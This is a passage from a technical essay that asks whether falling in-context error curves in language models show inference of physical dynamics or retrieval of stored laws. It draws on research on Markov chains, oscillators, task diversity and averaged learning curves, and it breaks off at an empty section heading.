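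Liu and colleagues measured the Bhattacharyya distance, which is about a quarter of the excess log loss when errors are small. By that measure, the ideal error for the four-state chain is about 1.5/L, or 0.015 at 100 steps and 0.0015 at 1,000. The ideal exponent is therefore 1, and if a model's error falls with a smaller exponent, it keeps shrinking as the context grows but becomes a larger and larger multiple of the ideal error.

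The estimate assumes that the chain moves freely among its states. Han, Jana and Wu (2021), in *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap*, studied the worst cases for chains with k states and n observations. If the influence of past states fades reasonably quickly, the best achievable loss is of order k²/n, which agrees with the count of constants. Without that condition, an extra factor of log(n/k²) appears for chains with at least three states. In their worst case, the chain stays in one state for much of the record and then enters states that the record barely covers. A good method for the ordinary case is to count transitions, adding one imaginary observation to each possible transition. If A occurred 25 times and B followed it 10 times in a four-state chain, the estimated probability that B follows A is (10 + 1)/(25 + 4), or 38%.

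On log-log axes, d/(2L) has the same slope for every d, so we can't tell from the slope what the model is estimating. The height of the curve is more informative. A predictor that is given the form of the noisy logistic map has two constants to estimate, r and the size of the noise, so its excess at 1,000 steps is about 0.001 nats. One that divides the range into 20 bins and counts transitions between them has up to 380 probabilities to estimate, so its excess would be about 0.19 nats. Morawski and colleagues point out that multiplying the excess by 2L gives the number of constants. For a language model, this works only if the model learns efficiently, since wasted data also raises the curve.

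In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) found this slope in physical systems. They trained 500 small transformers, each on a single dynamical system, and tested each on a different one. The gap between the long-run distribution of values in a network's forecasts and the true distribution fell roughly as 1/L. The weights had been trained on another system, so the relevant statistics must have come from the prompt. But simple counting also predicts 1/L, since the number of observed transitions grows with L and the excess loss depends on the squared error of the resulting frequencies. Bao, Lai and Gilpin conclude that the networks estimate how states follow one another, which does not require finding an equation of motion.

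A predictor that doesn't know the form of the rule has an unlimited number of constants to find. For many such problems, Bialek and colleagues show that the useful information in a record grows as a fractional power of its length L. If this information grows as the square root of L, the excess falls as L^(−1/2). An exponent below 1 may therefore come from an efficient learner that makes few assumptions or an inefficient one that makes many.

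### When perfect inference looks like retrieval

For a frictionless spring without noise, the expected pattern is reversed. Measured from the resting position, the readings obey

x(t+1) = c x(t) − x(t−1)

and the first three readings of the example spring already give c = 1.756. The fourth should then be 1.756 × 189 − 307, or about 25. On the scale of the prompt that is 525, which is exactly the true value.

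This calculation assumes the resting position is known. A predictor that doesn't know it can use the differences between successive readings, which follow the same rule. The first four readings then give c = 1.754 and a prediction of 355 for the fifth, whose true value is 354. A perfect reasoner's error would therefore drop to about one unit within five readings and stay at or below that level, as a retriever's would.

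After that, the only remaining error comes from rounding. Someone who knows c exactly and applies the rule to the last two rounded readings is typically off by 0.65 of a unit, and using the whole record can remove most of this error. On logarithmic axes, a fall from 0.65 to 0.065 looks the same as a fall from 65 to 6.5, so the units should be checked before interpreting a long straight line. A model whose error on this spring fell from 50 units to 5 over several hundred readings would be making very poor use of its data.

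Bialek and colleagues point out that a purely periodic system offers only a finite amount of information about its future, because prediction is complete once the phase is known. But the rule of a chaotic system can also be quick to find. The noise-free logistic map, for example, is a parabola with three unknown coefficients after rescaling, and four readings normally determine them up to rounding. Yet Liu and colleagues measured an error that kept falling over hundreds of steps, far longer than efficient estimation of a parabola would take. LLaMA-2 may have been learning the shape without assuming a parabola, estimating the coefficients badly, or matching the current value to earlier ones.

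Noise in the readings makes the error fall slowly again. If each reading of the spring has a random error of about 10 units, the first three readings give c only to within about 0.07. Later readings help average out the noise, and an ideal predictor's excess squared error eventually falls in proportion to 1/L. So whether an inferring model's error levels off or keeps falling depends at least as much on the data as on the model.

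### Error floors

The floor can hide continued learning. Some four-state chains are so random that even a predictor with the true probabilities loses 1 nat per step. On such a chain, an ideal learner loses 1.06 nats at L = 100 and 1.006 at L = 1,000. Its total loss falls by only about 5%, which looks like a plateau on most plots, but its excess over the floor falls tenfold.

Subtracting the floor solves this problem only if the value used for the floor is right. If the floor were taken as 0.99 instead of 1, the apparent excess would be 0.07 at 100 steps and 0.016 at 1,000. The exponent would then come out as 0.64, although the true value is 1. The Bhattacharyya distance avoids this problem because its floor is known to be zero.

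With real data, nobody knows the floor in advance, but Morawski and colleagues propose a way to estimate it from the sequence. They also prove that a predictor using only the last k readings stays above the floor by at least the ideal learner's excess after k readings. In the four-state chain, a model that ignored everything older than 100 steps would always have an excess of at least about 0.06 nats. Such a limit may also explain the plateau for Brownian motion.

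### Why a thousand readings may be worth a hundred

Successive readings of a physical system resemble each other, so each one adds less information than an independent measurement would. If someone reads the spring ten times as often, c becomes 2 cos(0.05), or 1.9975, and the stiffness can be inferred only from the difference of 0.0025 between c and 2. Three rounded readings near the turning point give c with an error of up to about 0.002, almost as large as that difference, so they barely distinguish the spring from an object moving at constant speed. With the original spacing, three readings gave the difference to within about 1%.

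Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, calculated the loss for a simpler problem. The prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The model has to work out the weights. If successive inputs are correlated, L pairs are worth only

L_eff = L (1 + ρ) / (k₂ + ρ)

independent pairs. Here ρ is the variance of the noise, and k₂ is the sum of an input's squared correlations with every input in the prompt, itself included, averaged over positions. Independent inputs have k₂ = 1. If correlations fade by a factor of e every 10 positions, k₂ is about 10. With ρ = 0.1, a prompt of 1,000 pairs is then worth about 110 independent ones.

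The formula applies when the correlations are short compared with the prompt and the new input is independent of the earlier ones. It was derived for a simplified form of attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different positions, but it also approximated the results of more realistic networks. A trajectory breaks the independence condition because the next state follows directly from the latest ones. Letey and colleagues found that a link between the new input and the context lowers the error, especially with softmax attention, the standard kind in language models. Reading the spring more often makes c harder to estimate but the next reading easier to guess, so a low error on a densely sampled trajectory is weak evidence that the model has found the constants.

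Correlation does not change the d/(2L) benchmark when the record is much longer than the system's memory because, as Bialek and colleagues note, there are still d numbers to learn from L observations. But the longer the memory, the more context it takes to reach that regime. Dai and colleagues give a bound for spectral learning, a classical method for hidden Markov models that they suggest may resemble what language models do. In their bound, other things being equal, the number of observations that guarantees a given accuracy grows as 1/(1 − λ₂), where λ₂ measures how long the memory is. A system with λ₂ = 0.99 may then need 50 times as much context as one with λ₂ = 0.5.

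### Learners that fall short of the benchmark

In *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, Joo and Klabjan (2025) measured how far small transformers lag behind an ideal predictor. They trained GPT-2-type networks on noisy curves built from waves of up to ten frequencies. The networks had to identify how many frequencies a curve contained and estimate the size of each wave. They needed at most about 10% more examples than the ideal predictor to reach easy accuracy targets, and about 45% more to reach the hardest.

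The networks' error kept falling as the number of examples grew, but their distance from the ideal predictor stopped shrinking after the first few examples. The same happened with a crude method that always averages all ten forms with equal weights. This suggests the networks may have estimated the waves reasonably well without properly identifying how many there were.

A constant gap in loss between a model and the ideal learner delays the model more as the target gets stricter. If a model's loss on the four-state chain is always 0.01 nats above the ideal learner's, the model needs 600 steps to reach an excess of 0.02 nats, while the ideal learner needs 300. To reach 0.012, they need 3,000 and 500. The model's excess never gets down to 0.01, so its curve ends in a plateau even though it retrieved nothing about the chain.

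Language models trained on ordinary text also fall short on coin tosses. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that as few as three example tosses considerably improved a model's probabilities, but that even 100 did not make them fully match a biased coin's. Some of that gap is unavoidable sampling error. Even an ideal estimator is typically off by 4 percentage points after 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. But within Pythia, a family of open models, the 12-billion-parameter version mostly did worse than the smaller ones. Sampling error doesn't depend on model size, so it can't explain that difference.

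## Does retrieval really stop improving early?

An ideal predictor that stores complete systems stops improving once it has identified the right one. Language models are not ideal predictors, so researchers have to check whether their retrieval also levels off early. The best evidence comes from tasks that separate what a model already knows from what it can learn only from the prompt. Most of these tasks involve words or simple regression. Their context length is the number of worked examples in the prompt, each an input with its answer, rather than the number of time steps.

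### Known tasks and new ones

Pan and colleagues tested models on 16 datasets with up to 32 examples in the prompt. When the labels were random, models could only recognize the task, and accuracy stayed largely flat as examples were added. Accuracy rose in large models when the labels were arbitrary symbols, which models had to learn to match to the texts from the prompt. Recognition helped early, since even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters scored about 10 percentage points above chance with eight randomly labelled examples, and larger models did little better. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with correct labels.

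A flat curve was not always a sign of retrieval, though. Small models had nearly flat curves with symbols too, because they failed to learn the new pairing. The curves were also flatter for deciding whether one sentence follows from another than for judging sentiment, which is easier.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, found a sharper contrast in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. In their knowledge task, the prompt lists countries with their capitals, and the model supplies the next capital. One example raised accuracy from 0 to 70%, and further examples added little. In their categorisation task, the answer is 0 for a string of fewer than six characters and 1 for a longer one. Accuracy passed 80% only after more than seven examples.

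This is close to the contrast that the argument from the learning curve depends on, but the two curves start far apart because guessing gets 50% on the strings and almost nothing on the capitals. The model already knew the capitals, and the first example mainly showed that the task was to give them. The model also improved more slowly on the strings than it had to. If all lengths from 1 to 10 are equally common, an ideal learner that knew the rule was a cutoff on length would be right about 95% of the time after seven examples.

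Another of their tasks fits the premise less well. The prompt contained pairs of digits, and the answer was 1 if the second was at least as large as the first. The model was right 57% of the time after 8 examples and 71% after 16. It surely saw comparisons of two numbers in training, so it seems to have been slowly identifying a rule it already had. Examples may also help retrieval in other ways. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) found in *Memorization in In-Context Learning* that prompts with examples usually brought out more memorised training data than prompts without them.

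### Retrieval first, learning later

*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) explains both kinds of curve with a single ideal predictor. The paper assumes that training tasks come in clusters. Each task is a linear rule, y = w·x plus noise, and the weights w within a cluster scatter around a centre. Given the examples in a prompt, the predictor raises the probability of the clusters that fit them, which is retrieval, and shifts each cluster's centre towards the weights that the examples imply, which is learning.

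A case with a single weight shows how differently these two effects can be timed. Suppose one cluster has its centre at w = 1 and the other at w = −1. The tasks in each have a standard deviation of 0.1, the predictor expects noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the prompt comes from a task with w = 0.8. If the inputs have a typical size of 1, each example gives about 1.6 nats of evidence for the nearer cluster, so after three examples the odds are about 120 to 1. The centre moves much more slowly. After k examples it has covered a fraction

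kδ / (1 + kδ)

of the distance to the true weight. Here δ is the variance within a cluster divided by the variance of the noise, or 0.01. The error in w therefore drops from 0.8 to about 0.2 within three examples and is still 0.18 after ten. It then falls to 0.10 after 100 examples and to 0.02 after 1,000. (Lin and Lee assume that the labels in the prompt happen to be exact, although the predictor allows for noise.)

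Retrieval stops improving early in this example, but the curve continues to improve. With the same predictor, an experiment that ended at 30 examples would show something close to a plateau, and one that began at 100 would show a steady fall. The length of the near-plateau depends on δ. If the expected noise were 0.01 instead of 1, δ would be 100, and a single example would move the centre 99% of the way.

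The nearest cluster can also be the wrong one, and then error may rise before it falls. Lin and Lee call this early ascent and prove that, under the following conditions, error is higher with some number of examples than with none. The model must have reached the lowest possible error on its training tasks, which must be noisy linear rules from clusters with Gaussian scatter. The cluster that the prompt most resembles, in both inputs and labels, must predict worse than the model does with no examples. The scatter within clusters must also be small enough. The theorem does not give the number of examples or how large the rise is, and it doesn't cover non-linear rules or imperfectly trained models.

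Language models sometimes show the pattern. Lin and Lee cite GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where accuracy was 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. They also gave GPT-3.5 an English question with its Korean translation, followed by a question about the colour of a banana. The model answered the second question in Korean instead of translating it.

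Their experiment with GPT-4 used numbers, so it is a little closer to trajectories. The examples in the prompt followed a deliberately biased version of addition.

| Examples | Answers that fit ordinary addition | Answers that fit biased addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% |

One example was enough for the model to retrieve ordinary addition, and a second added little, which fits the premise that retrieval plateaus early. But the examples came from the biased rule, and performance measured against that rule hardly changed at first and improved most between two and eight examples. The right-hand column alone therefore doesn't show that retrieval happened.

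By the same reasoning, random labels should eventually do harm, because a model that learns from the prompt will start to fit them. Lin and Lee extended the earlier random-label experiments beyond 32 examples, using newer models that accept longer prompts, and the error began to rise. So the flat curves that Pan and colleagues measured, in an experiment designed to isolate retrieval, were probably the early part of a longer curve. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) also found that predictions almost always depend on the labels in the prompt, although models struggle to fully overcome preferences from training.

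### How training decides between the two

A model's ability to do more than choose among stored tasks depends partly on how many different tasks it was trained on. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear rules with eight unknown weights, using up to 16 examples per prompt. They varied the number of different rules in training and compared each network's predictions with those of two ideal predictors. One averages all the training rules, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt better. The other, ridge regression, estimates the weights from the prompt's examples, with only the assumption that the weights follow a bell curve around zero.

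With up to 64 training rules, the networks behaved like the predictor that chooses among stored rules. They did as well as possible on the rules from training and poorly on new ones. With more rules, their predictions moved towards ridge regression, and the effect of longer training reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Below that threshold, longer training on the same rules brought a network closer to choosing among stored rules, while above it, longer training brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though choosing among stored rules would have given a lower training error. At 32,768 rules, networks solved new problems about as well as ridge regression did.

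The two ideal predictors would be hard to tell apart from their learning curves alone. By a rough calculation, picking out one of 64 stored rules takes four or five examples in this setting, fewer than the eight or more needed to estimate eight weights, but picking out one of 32,768 takes around ten. Retrieval from a large store of tasks can therefore produce a curve much like that of estimation. Raventós and colleagues could distinguish the two because they compared individual predictions and tested the networks on rules outside the training set.

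Later work supports the basic finding. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the transition remains when the training tasks have more structure, and that it doesn't depend on which tasks the test uses. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that sufficiently diverse training can let a model solve tasks that had zero probability under the training distribution.

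There is less agreement on whether the ability to solve new tasks lasts. According to *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), when the training tasks are diverse enough, this ability appears first and is later replaced by a solution specialised to those tasks. More diversity delays this change but doesn't prevent it. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) instead proposes that models trained on more than about 7,000 tasks never switch to memorising them. That figure is extrapolated from how fast the delay grew with the number of tasks, so it can't rule out an extremely late switch. If the first account is right, two models trained on the same physics for different lengths of time could produce different learning curves on the same trajectory.

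Architecture also affects whether a model uses the data in its prompt. *On the Importance of Gating* (Tong, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) studied state-space models, an alternative to transformers that compresses the prompt into a memory of fixed size. Many of these models have a gate that makes older input fade. In the task, labels were mostly fixed but occasionally flipped. A model could do fairly well by memorising the usual labels, but only the prompt showed which ones had flipped. Strong gating led models to memorise first and to use the prompt much later, or in some experiments not at all. Such a model could have a flat curve even though its memory was large enough to use the data.

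Training on long texts appears to have the opposite effect. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, fine-tuned Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, each with eight documents attached. As more of the documents came from the subject of the question, the models got better at using helpful documents but did worse without documents or with misleading ones. They also trained models with up to 750 million parameters from scratch on the same amount of text, in windows of different lengths. Accuracy on questions that test stored knowledge peaked at windows of about 2,000 tokens and then declined. They suggest that models learn to store less information when the context usually supplies it. A falling error curve in a model trained on long contexts may therefore partly reflect weaker stored knowledge, which leaves more for the prompt to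 supply.

### Improvement without the rule

A model's accuracy on a new task can rise without the model having found the rule. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, De Wynter (2025) tested four models, including GPT-4o, on nine tasks such as checking a path through a maze or looking for a fixed pattern in a string. The data used as little ordinary language as possible, so that the models had to depend on the examples. Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than the few that people often assume are enough.

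De Wynter then drew the test questions from a different distribution than the examples, such as mazes of a different size. Accuracy fell as the two distributions grew more different, although someone who knew the rule would have stayed just as accurate. The drop was largest for prompts that made the model write out its reasoning, which had most often given the best results. Simple methods such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour matching also beat the models' average accuracy on half of the tasks.

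When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy began much lower, rose more steeply and nearly reached the level achieved with the original instructions. Answers in the wrong format counted as errors, so some of that steep rise probably came from models working out the answer format rather than the task. A trajectory prompt with no instructions also leaves the format unspecified, which could steepen the first part of its curve.

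Learning curves can also keep rising because the model uses similar examples. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues found that performance kept improving with thousands of examples on many datasets with large numbers of labels. They attribute the benefit to attention to similar examples rather than to learning the task. If so, the benefit is related to copying.

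### From examples to trajectories

The regression experiments are the closest of these to physics, because the next reading of a linear system is also a weighted sum of earlier readings. A similar effect of training appears with real trajectories. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, a network trained on linear systems got better at predicting unfamiliar ones until it had seen about 62 million training examples, and then got worse. The paper describes this as overfitting, which is consistent with the network gradually specialising in its training systems.

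The threshold is much harder to apply to a language model. Raventós and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks and count them. Nobody knows how many dynamical systems appear as columns of numbers in a model's training data, and the count would probably differ greatly between oscillators and, say, chemical reactions. The mix of tasks may matter as well as their number. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, whose experiments include systems with random disturbances, finds that training mixes with heavy tails, in which extreme tasks are less rare, make it easier to select the right task when conditions change but worsen generalisation, especially when data are scarce.

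Identification may also take longer with trajectories than with capitals. Evidence for a task grows faster when the examples favour it more clearly, as *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) confirms with trained transformers, and successive readings of a slow system may favour it only weakly. *Test-Time Forecasting* (2026) generated 512 linear systems, each with two damped oscillations, and discarded 299 because the two frequencies were too close to tell apart within a prompt of 128 steps. It required the oscillations to drift in and out of step at least twice. This is a practical rule rather than a strict limit, since ten exact readings of the full eight-number state would normally determine such a system. But a model that can't use exact readings so efficiently could still be identifying a stored system after a hundred steps.

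Whether retrieval seems to stop improving also depends on how performance is measured. Most of the word tasks are scored by accuracy, and an improvement from 98% to 99.8% looks flat on an accuracy plot even though the error has dropped tenfold. Trajectory studies plot error on a logarithmic axis, where a drop that size is easy to see. A retrieval curve that levels off in the word experiments might therefore still be falling if it were plotted that way.

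## How can retrieval produce a curve that keeps falling?

A model can rely on laws it stored in training and still have a prediction error that falls for hundreds of steps. The published curve may average trajectories that the model recognised after different numbers of steps. The stored systems may be so alike that telling them apart takes a lot of data. The model may recognise the right law early but rely on it only gradually. Or it may recall the form of the law and fit the constants to the prompt, in which case the error falls because its estimates of the constants improve.

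### Averages of sudden steps

If a model recognises each trajectory all at once, its predictions are poor before that point and as good as they will get after it, so its error on a single trajectory drops in one step. Some trajectories are easier to recognise than others, so the drops come at different context lengths, and the error averaged over many trajectories falls smoothly.

To find the shape of that slope, suppose that at every time step the model has a small chance μ of recognising a trajectory it hasn't recognised yet. The chance that it still hasn't done so after L steps is about e^(−μL). If μ varies between trajectories according to a gamma distribution (a flexible family of distributions for positive numbers) with shape a and rate b, the average share of unrecognised trajectories is

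(1 + L/b)^(−a)

When L is much larger than b, this is a power law with exponent a. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* (Murre and Chessa, 2011) derived the formula for students who learn at different speeds. The average of μ is a/b, which is 0.1 when a = 1 and b = 10. The table compares the unrecognised share in this case with the share in two other cases that have the same average μ.

| L | μ = 0.1 for every trajectory | Gamma, a = 1 and b = 10 | μ spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.19 |
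|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.01 | 0.0000003 |

With the gamma distribution, the share of trajectories still unrecognised falls about ninefold between 100 and 1,000 steps, close to a power law with an exponent of 1. The decline is slow because the easy trajectories are recognised first. The average μ of those that remain is a/(b + L), which falls from 0.1 at the start to 0.05 after 10 steps and 0.009 after 100. If each trajectory's error drops straight from 50 units to 1 when it is recognised, the average error still falls gradually, from 25.5 units at L = 10 to 5.5 at L = 100 and 1.5 at L = 1,000.

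In the last column, where no trajectory is very hard to recognise, the share falls slowly at first and then collapses. A power law that continues indefinitely therefore needs some trajectories with a μ close to zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for repeated attempts at a problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. But the average of this chance over many problems can still follow a power law. Under mild conditions, the power law has exponent b if and only if the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. In data from Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, Schaeffer and colleagues found exponential improvement on each problem and a power law overall.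 If a learning curve arises in this way, its exponent measures how common the hardest trajectories are, not how the model learns from any one of them.

### An old warning from psychology

Psychologists have known about this problem since the 1930s, when, according to *Slow or sudden*, a review of research on learning curves, Krechevsky insisted that only studies of individuals could give valid information about behaviour. In 1956, Estes worked out which curves keep their shape when averaged across people. *Combining Information from Multiple Participants*, a textbook chapter by Farrell and Lewandowsky, explains that a function does so if each of its constants either stands alone or multiplies something that depends only on the amount of practice. A quadratic such as a + bx + cx², where x is the amount of practice, therefore keeps its shape, but an exponential whose rate varies between people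 doesn't, because the rate is inside the exponent.

Power laws with varying exponents fail the test too. If the error falls as L^(−0.5) on half of the trajectories and as L^(−1.5) on the other half, the average error falls with an exponent of about 0.50 between 100 and 1,000 steps, because the faster half contributes almost nothing to it.

The chapter also describes a close parallel in psychology. Many psychologists believed that skills improve with practice according to a power law. In 2000, Heathcote and colleagues found that exponential curves fit individual learners better, and attributed the power law to averaging. Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam argued in 2004 that individual animals often learn abruptly, which a group average hides. Harris later fitted curves to individual rats and found that responding often began late but then increased fairly gradually. So smooth averages don't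 always hide steps, and for language models we have to check the individual curves.

Language models improve suddenly on at least one simple task. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, gave GPT-3.5 models sequences of coin tosses that repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. With little context, the models continued with random-looking tosses, but with more, they switched sharply to repeating the pattern. The probability they gave to correct continuations followed an S-shaped curve with stable plateaus. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that smooth learning curves on other tasks may hide similar jumps.

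They interpret the jumps as a sign that the models act on the single most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over several. That doesn't quite follow, because averaging can also produce abrupt changes. Under a repeating pattern, each toss is certain, while a fair coin gives it a probability of 50%, so each toss that matches the pattern doubles the odds in the pattern's favour. An ideal predictor that averaged over both hypotheses would go from 1% to 99% confidence in the pattern in about 13 tosses. On a curve that runs to 1,000 steps, either kind of change would look sudden.

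Averages of sudden steps probably don't explain the curves for physical systems. Liu and colleagues averaged over only ten trajectories, so the share not yet recognised can fall only in steps of a tenth. If the error before recognition is similar in every trajectory, the average can fall about tenfold before the last step takes it to the floor. Their ten Lorenz trajectories also shared the same constants and started close together, so it is unclear why some would be much harder to recognise than others.

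Ten trajectories may be enough, though, if uncertainty falls smoothly on each one instead of vanishing in a step. Murre and Chessa simulated groups of learners whose curves were exponential but had different rates. For groups of more than a few learners, a power law usually fit the average better than an exponential did. An ideal predictor's uncertainty about which stored system it is predicting also falls exponentially, at a rate that depends on the system. We should therefore be more suspicious of an average over different systems than of an average over repeated runs of one system.

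### Libraries of near-identical systems

Retrieval can also produce a falling curve on a single trajectory. An ideal predictor chooses quickly between very different stored systems, but it keeps refining its choice between nearly identical ones as more data arrive. For example, a model might have stored 99 coins, with probabilities of heads of 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%, and be given a prompt from the 60% coin. Each toss gives only about 0.0002 nats of evidence against the 61% coin, so it takes more than 20,000 tosses to rule out the 59% and 61% coins with 99% confidence.

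Until then the predictor averages over the coins that still fit. After 100 tosses, about ten coins lie within the typical sampling error, and after 1,000 tosses about three do. Their average is almost the same as the share of heads, which is the estimate someone without a library would use. The excess loss is therefore about 1/(2L), the benchmark for estimating one constant. The steep collapse that distinguishes identification from estimation begins only after several thousand tosses. An experiment that stopped at 1,000 tosses would show the curve expected from estimation, even though the model already had the answer in memory.

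The two predictors that Raventós and colleagues compared with their networks have the same relationship. The one that chooses among M stored rules predicts with the weights

ŵ = Σ wᵢ exp(−Sᵢ/2σ²) / Σ exp(−Sᵢ/2σ²)

where wᵢ are the weights of stored rule i, Sᵢ is the sum of the squared errors that this rule would have made on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. To get ridge regression, which estimates the weights from the data, we replace the sum over stored rules with an integral over a bell curve of all possible rules. Retrieval from a dense library and estimation are therefore the same calculation, over a list in one case and over a continuous range in the other.

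Such a library is more plausible for systems with few constants. A hundred pendulums with different frequencies would cover most of the range at a spacing of about 1%, and a model's training data could easily include that many in textbooks, exercises and simulation code. A library of the four-state Markov chains that Liu and colleagues used would have to be much larger. Even if every transition probability were a multiple of 5%, which is coarser than 1,000 steps can resolve, there would be 1,771 possible rows in a transition table and about 10^13 possible tables, more than the number of tokens in LLaMA-2's training text.

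A dense library doesn't explain a long decline on clean data either. On the noise-free spring, the first few readings determine the frequency almost completely, so the curve should flatten early whether the predictor searches a list of frequencies or solves for c.

### Gradual trust in the right law

Another possibility is that the model finds the right law early but gives it little weight at first. Its prediction would then blend the law's forecast with one from a generic method, such as continuing the recent trend. If the generic forecast is off by 50 units and the law's by 1, a blend with 20% weight on the generic forecast is off by about 10. As that weight shrinks, the error falls, even though the model learns nothing more about how the system moves.

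An ideal predictor would not behave like this for long, because the law's more accurate forecasts are evidence for the law. Suppose that both forecasts have bell-shaped errors, and that the generic forecast's errors are typically three times as large. Each reading then gives about 0.65 nats of evidence for the law. Even if the odds started at 1,000 to 1 against the law, an ideal predictor would be 99% confident in it after 18 steps. Gradual trust could therefore explain a large fall in error over hundreds of steps only if the model used its evidence poorly.

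Language models may well use evidence inefficiently, and the shape of the curve depends on how they do so. The efficiency coefficient that Arora and colleagues fitted to their curves discounts every example by the same factor. A coefficient of 0.02 would turn the 18 steps into 900, but on a logarithmic axis this would only shift the curve to the right, and the drop would be just as steep. In their small networks, the coefficient tended to rise with the length of each example. For trajectories, this suggests that a model might be slower to assign a law high probability when the readings are close together and each adds little new information.

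The curve falls over a longer range of context lengths if the model discounts later evidence more heavily than earlier evidence, as *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* assumes. If the odds start even and L steps provide 0.2√L nats of evidence for the law, the weight on the generic forecast is 0.35 after 10 steps, 0.12 after 100 and 0.002 after 1,000. The error falls over the whole range, but the line on logarithmic axes bends downwards, with a slope of about 0.5 between 10 and 100 steps and 1.8 between 100 and 1,000. A straight line would require the evidence to grow even more slowly, with the logarithm of L. Over a single factor of ten in context length, with noisy data, a bent line and a straight one could be hard to tell apart.

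### Textbook laws with fitted constants

In physics, the most natural form of retrieval is partial, with the model recalling the form of a law and estimating its constants from the prompt. The small networks that Kantamneni and colleagues trained on oscillators had to do this. In Lin and Lee's model, estimating the constants corresponds to moving the centre of a cluster, whereas a dense library and gradual trust change only the clusters' probabilities. Fitting constants to noisy readings produces the ordinary estimation curve.

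A spring with some friction shows how little the curve can reveal about the origin of the law. Measured from the resting position, and with a small random disturbance at every step, its readings obey

x(t+1) = c x(t) − e x(t−1) + disturbance

where c and e depend on the stiffness of the spring, the mass, the friction and the time step. A model that had recalled the law of the damped oscillator would have to fit c and e. A model that knew no physics, but predicted each reading as a weighted sum of the last two, would have to fit the same two numbers. Both would also need the size of the disturbances. With three constants each, they have the same ideal excess of 1.5/L. The textbook law narrows the range of plausible values, which helps with the first few readings and makes almost no difference after that.

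In other systems, a predictor that uses the law has fewer constants to fit than one that doesn't, which lowers its curve, but more efficient learning would also lower the curve.

One argument for calling this retrieval rather than inference is that the law is the hard part. People took centuries to find the laws of motion, but a student can fit a stiffness in an afternoon. Liu and colleagues write in their title that language models learn governing principles, and most readers will take this to mean that the models find the principles in the data. A model that fits constants to a remembered equation has not done that, and it might fail on a system whose law is in no textbook.

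Recalling a law and fitting its constants can also reasonably be called inference. An astronomer who fits an orbit to a new comet takes the law of gravity from a book, but has to work out the orbit from observations. The law predicts where this comet will be next month only once its constants have been fitted. A fitted law also applies to states that the system has not yet visited, such as a wider swing of the same spring. A model that recalls the right law and fits it may therefore infer more than one that builds a rule from the data alone.

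It seems most accurate to say that the model retrieves the form of the equation and infers the constants. The falling part of the curve is then evidence only about the constants. The model would infer the dynamics in the sense that it works out how this particular spring moves, but the curve would not be evidence that it had worked out how springs move in general.

### Stored numbers and stored laws

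Liu and colleagues argue against memorised series by comparing 10^3000 possible series with 10^12 training tokens. In one respect this understates the case against memorisation, because each series takes up many tokens. Each of its 1,000 steps needs about four, three for the digits and one for the comma, so even a training text with nothing else in it would hold only about 250 million such series.

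But that count also includes series that none of the systems could produce. Excluding them still leaves more than 10^200 distinguishable series of 1,000 steps for the noise-free logistic map at r = 3.9, where small differences grow by a factor of about 1.6 per step on average. After rescaling, a clean spring's series depends only on the frequency and the starting point of the swing. Just a few billion of these series differ by more than a unit or so, which makes memorised series much harder to rule out for the spring.

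Even for chaotic systems, the count does not rule out stored laws. A table with one entry for each of the 701 values from 150 to 850 would predict every logistic map series to within two or three units, and a one-line formula generates the table.

Even if a model recalled the Lorenz equations with their textbook constants (10, 28 and 8/3), it would still have to fit them to the data. The prompt contained only x, rescaled to an arbitrary range, with no mention of the time step. The model would have to work out the scale, the offset, the time step and the current values of the two hidden variables. A predictor that did this efficiently would need only a short stretch of clean readings. Efficient use of the Lorenz equations therefore explains the long decline that Liu and colleagues measured no better than efficient discovery of them does.

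The random Markov chains are much better evidence against retrieval, because the error fell even though the probabilities could only have come from the prompt. This shows that LLaMA-2 can extract statistics from a string of digits, which makes it more plausible, but doesn't prove, that it did something similar with the Lorenz system. The error fell roughly as a power law in both cases, even though the model could have recalled the constants only for the Lorenz system. That is a reason to doubt that the shape of the curve can distinguish retrieval from inference.

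### Looking at one trajectory at a time

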